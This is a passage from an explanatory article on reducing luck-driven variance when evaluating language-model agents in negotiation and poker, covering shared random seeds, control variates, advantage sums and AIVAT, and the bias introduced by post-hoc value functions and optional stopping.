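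*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on multiple-choice questions. In a comparison of Llama models with one and three billion parameters on computer science questions, the method needed 40% fewer samples for the same accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, but there was almost none for very different models. The method requires access to the models' token probabilities and, in its simple form, a shared vocabulary. Outsiders therefore can't use it on most commercial models, but developers can use it to compare versions of their own models.

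Coupling does not bias average scores, but it can change a ranking based on wins. If 50 is the better demand, B beats A in 28% of episodes and loses in 18% with separate random numbers. With shared numbers, B wins 10% and never loses. The difference between B's win and loss rates is 10 points either way, but with three or more models the order can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example in which the model that ranks last with separate numbers ranks first with shared ones.

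The saving may be much smaller in a negotiation, though this is an argument rather than a measured result. Once one seller has written "I could do 60" and the other "What's your budget?", the next random number applies to two different sentences. The buyer then replies differently to each, and the shared numbers no longer push both episodes in the same direction.

The customer-service experiment is consistent with this argument. Runs of the same task that shared a seed had correlations of only −0.09 to 0.07. The simulated customer's first message differed in 59% of these pairs, even at temperature 0, so the runs didn't share all their randomness. But the correlation was still only 0.04 in pairs with identical first messages. Zhang, Ren and colleagues concluded that they had to run more trials to reduce sampling noise.

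Shared seeds work much better where early luck has lasting effects. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) simulated an economy of 100 households with a government that learns to set taxes, with and without a basic income. Most correlations between runs with the same seed were above 0.9. At 0.9, each run is as informative as ten independent ones. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which tax regime the government settled into, and that the basic income changed that regime only slightly.

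If the counterpart is a program, the evaluator can use the same random numbers for the same events in different runs, even after the conversations diverge. Sakib (2026) did this in *Luck Is Not Skill* while training an agent to use unreliable office software. Each random number was assigned to a particular event, such as the second attempt to look up a certain order, so two runs used the same number for that event even if they differed elsewhere. In a negotiation, the evaluator could draw one number between 0 and 1 for the buyer's decision in round three and reuse it in every run. If the number is 0.35, the buyer accepts any offer that its program would accept with a probability above 35%. Two sellers who make similar offers in that round then usually get the same answer.

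This removes only the counterpart's share of the noise, because each tested model still samples its own words. The evaluator should also use new numbers in every scenario. Sakib points out that reusing one set makes an average less precise, even though it makes the comparison between agents more precise.

### Subtracting luck from a score

The evaluator can also correct a score directly, without a second agent to compare. Suppose X is the seller's gain in an episode, and W is something else about the episode whose average the evaluator already knows. The corrected score is

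X − c × (W − average of W),

for any fixed number c. The term in brackets averages zero, so the correction leaves the average score unchanged. W is called a **control variate**. The variance of the corrected score is

Var(X) + c² Var(W) − 2c Cov(X, W),

which is smallest when c = Cov(X, W)/Var(W).

In the one-demand example, the evaluator draws the buyer's value from a range of 0 to 100, so it knows the average is 50. The seller is lucky to meet a buyer with a value of 80 and unlucky to meet one with a value of 30. Suppose the evaluator guesses that the seller's prospects equal half the buyer's value, so c = 1/2. A seller that demands 50 earns nothing from the buyer with a value of 30 but scores 0 + 10 = 10. If it meets the buyer with a value of 80, it earns 50 and scores 50 − 15 = 35.

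| Estimate of the seller's prospects | Score if the buyer's value is 30 | Score if it is 80 | Average | Variance | Episodes for ±3 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 0 | 50 | 25 | 625 | 267 |
| Half the buyer's value | 10 | 35 | 25 | 208 | 89 |
| Three-quarters of the buyer's value | 15 | 27.5 | 25 | 156 | 67 |
| Perfect | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

The perfect estimate is 50 when the buyer's value is at least 50 and zero otherwise, and it averages 25. With this estimate, the corrected score is 25 in every episode, so a single impasse is enough to determine the policy's ex ante value. The pair still lost 30 dollars in that impasse, because the correction changes only what the score estimates about the seller.

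The corrected score has the right average even when the evaluator's estimate is wrong, which matters because an evaluator with a perfect estimate would not need to run the test. Suppose the seller demands 70 but the estimate assumes 50. The corrected score is 25 for buyers with values below 50, −25 for those between 50 and 70, and 45 for the rest. These average 21 dollars, the true value of demanding 70, and the variance is 604, compared with 1,029 for the raw score. A very bad estimate can add noise, however. In the table's example, any c above 1.5 makes the variance larger than the raw score's.

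### Correcting every random step

An episode usually contains several random steps. The **advantage sum** corrects each one whose probabilities the evaluator knows. It needs a **value function**, which estimates the final result from any point in the episode:

corrected score = result − Σ (estimate after the step − average estimate over all possible outcomes of the step).

Each bracket averages zero for any value function that the evaluator fixed beforehand, because the average in it uses the true probabilities. If the value function is perfect and the evaluator can correct every random step, the average before each step equals the estimate after the previous one. The brackets then add up to the result minus the starting value, so the corrected score always equals the starting value.

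Suppose the seller demands 50 or 70 dollars with equal probability, which earns it 23 dollars on average. It meets a buyer with a value of 60, demands 70 and earns nothing. Before choosing its demand, the seller could expect 25 dollars from this buyer, 2 more than its average, so it had 2 dollars of good luck in meeting this buyer. It then had 25 dollars of bad luck in demanding 70, because that reduced the expected 25 dollars to zero. The corrected score subtracts the good luck and adds back the bad luck, giving 0 − 2 + 25 = 23.

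An evaluator who doesn't know the seller's probabilities can't correct for the seller's choice of demand. With the same estimates, this episode would score −2, which no actual sale could produce. But the average is still right, and correcting for the buyer's value alone lowers the variance from 831 to 155.

Poker researchers developed these methods because the result of a hand depends so heavily on the cards. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) combines a correction for the cards with one for the moves of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It also averages over the hidden cards that this player could have held, because the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way. In no-limit Texas hold'em, it reduced the standard deviation of the results by 68%, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it by only 18%,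 which saves about a third of the hands.

Pluribus, a poker program, played 10,000 hands at tables with five human players and lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). The standard error was 88, so the loss was weak evidence about its skill. AIVAT's correction changed the result to a gain of 48 with a standard error of 25. A player that only broke even would do this well about 3% of the time, so the corrected score was evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents, although it had lost money.

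The programmers could make this correction because they knew the probability of each of Pluribus's moves. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, analysed the same hands without those probabilities. Correcting only for the cards with an established method gave a standard error of 85, barely below the uncorrected 88. Their own method, which gives less weight to hands whose value estimates are uncertain, reduced it to 75, but this weighting can introduce bias.

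Researchers now use AIVAT to test language models at poker. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, examined 71,439 hands played by 15 LLM agent set-ups and found that AIVAT typically reduced the variance by a factor of 54. *PokerSkill* (2026) puts the factor at about 30, which makes 5,000 corrected hands as informative as 150,000 raw ones. The raw hands would have cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model set-up.

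The evaluator doesn't need to see inside the tested models, because the luck correction uses the strategy of a fixed opponent. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models each play 5,000 hands against their company's poker program, for about $5,200 in total. But that program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the test can't measure how much a model would lose to an opponent who noticed that the model was predictable. A luck-corrected negotiation score against a fixed program would have the same limitation.

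### Choices made after seeing the results

The average score is no longer guaranteed to be correct if the evaluator chooses the value function after seeing the episodes. Suppose the evaluator sees ten buyers and then adopts a value function that gives 0 for exactly those ten buyers' values and 1,000 for every other value. All ten buyers now look like terrible luck, and the correction adds about 1,000 dollars to each score.

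A computer that searches for a good fit can find a similar function, even though nobody would propose one openly. Kim and Sandholm fitted value functions to the Pluribus hands with a separate adjustable number for each situation. When they minimised the variance, all 14 players appeared to have won more than 2 big blinds per hand. Poker players consider 0.1 an immense win rate, and the players can't all win because they win money from each other. Kim and Sandholm then searched for significant results and "proved" both that every player had won and that every player had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰. They conclude that an evaluator must fix the value function before seeing the data.

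Li, Chen and Huang show that a slightly looser rule is enough, under which the value function may learn from earlier games as long as no game affects its own correction. In simulations of a small poker game, a value function that learned this way reached the most demanding precision target with 26% fewer hands than a fixed one. Estimating a single multiplier such as c from the several hundred episodes being scored also does little harm, since one number can't fit much noise, but setting it from a pilot avoids even that.

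The choice of when to stop can also spoil a result. An evaluator might save episodes by checking the 95% interval after each one and stopping as soon as it excludes zero. Li, Chen and Huang simulated this rule for agents with no real advantage, with checks starting at the 30th hand and a limit of 5,000 hands. The rule produced a false finding in 61% of cases.

A **confidence sequence** is wider than an ordinary confidence interval but remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. With one version, which is only approximately valid, AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed to reach a precision of one big blind by a median factor of 74. In the simulation with no real advantage, that version's false-alarm rate was 10.4% instead of the intended 5%. An exact version avoids the excess false alarms, but AIVAT then reduced the number of hands by a factor of only about 1.4. The exact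 version's width depends on the largest possible payoff, which in poker is far greater than the typical one. Gains in a price negotiation vary less, so the exact version should lose less of the reduction there.

### What a negotiation test can correct

Negotiation lacks two things that make AIVAT effective in poker. Evaluators seldom know the probabilities of a closed model's moves, and they have no trusted value function for free conversation. Even with an open model, the probability of offering 60 dollars is the sum of the probabilities of all the messages that make that offer, and nobody can list them all.

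| Random step | Does the evaluator know the probabilities? |
|---|---|
| Choice of scenario and private values | Yes, if the evaluator draws them |
| Roles and first mover | Yes, if the evaluator assigns them at random |
| Moves of a programmed counterpart | Yes |
| Moves of a language model | No, but repeated sampling can replace them |

To replace the missing probabilities, the evaluator could stop at the seller's offer in round three, ask the model for nine other moves from the same transcript, and subtract the value function's average estimate for those nine from its estimate for the real one. The difference averages zero because all ten moves come from the same distribution. This requires nine extra calls for each corrected move, so it makes sense only if finishing an episode takes a lot of compute and the value function is fairly good.

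A good value function is easiest to obtain against a programmed counterpart. The calculation behind Zhang and colleagues' reference policy gives a value for every position. These values assume an ideal bargainer, so they will overstate what a weaker agent can expect, but that affects only how much noise is removed. For two language models in free conversation, a simple formula based on the latest offers might be enough. The evaluator can test on earlier episodes whether this formula reduces the variance.

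An evaluator that knows only its own random draws can still correct for the scenarios and private values. In the one-demand example, estimating the pair's efficiency of 75% to within 3 points took about 710 episodes with the ratio of the totals. The evaluator also knows that the available surplus averages 50 dollars. Using the surplus as a control variate for the joint gain, with c = 1.25, reduces the number of episodes to about 360.

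That saving is large because the buyer's value alone determines how each episode ends. Language models add sampling noise, which this correction doesn't remove. With the standard deviations from the earlier worked example, even a perfect correction for the scenario would remove only 11% of the variance in a single run.

Correcting for the scenario adds nothing to a comparison of two agents that face the same scenarios, because both scores receive the same correction and it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The correction is useful for estimating one agent's average score, or for comparing agents tested on different draws from the same set of scenarios.
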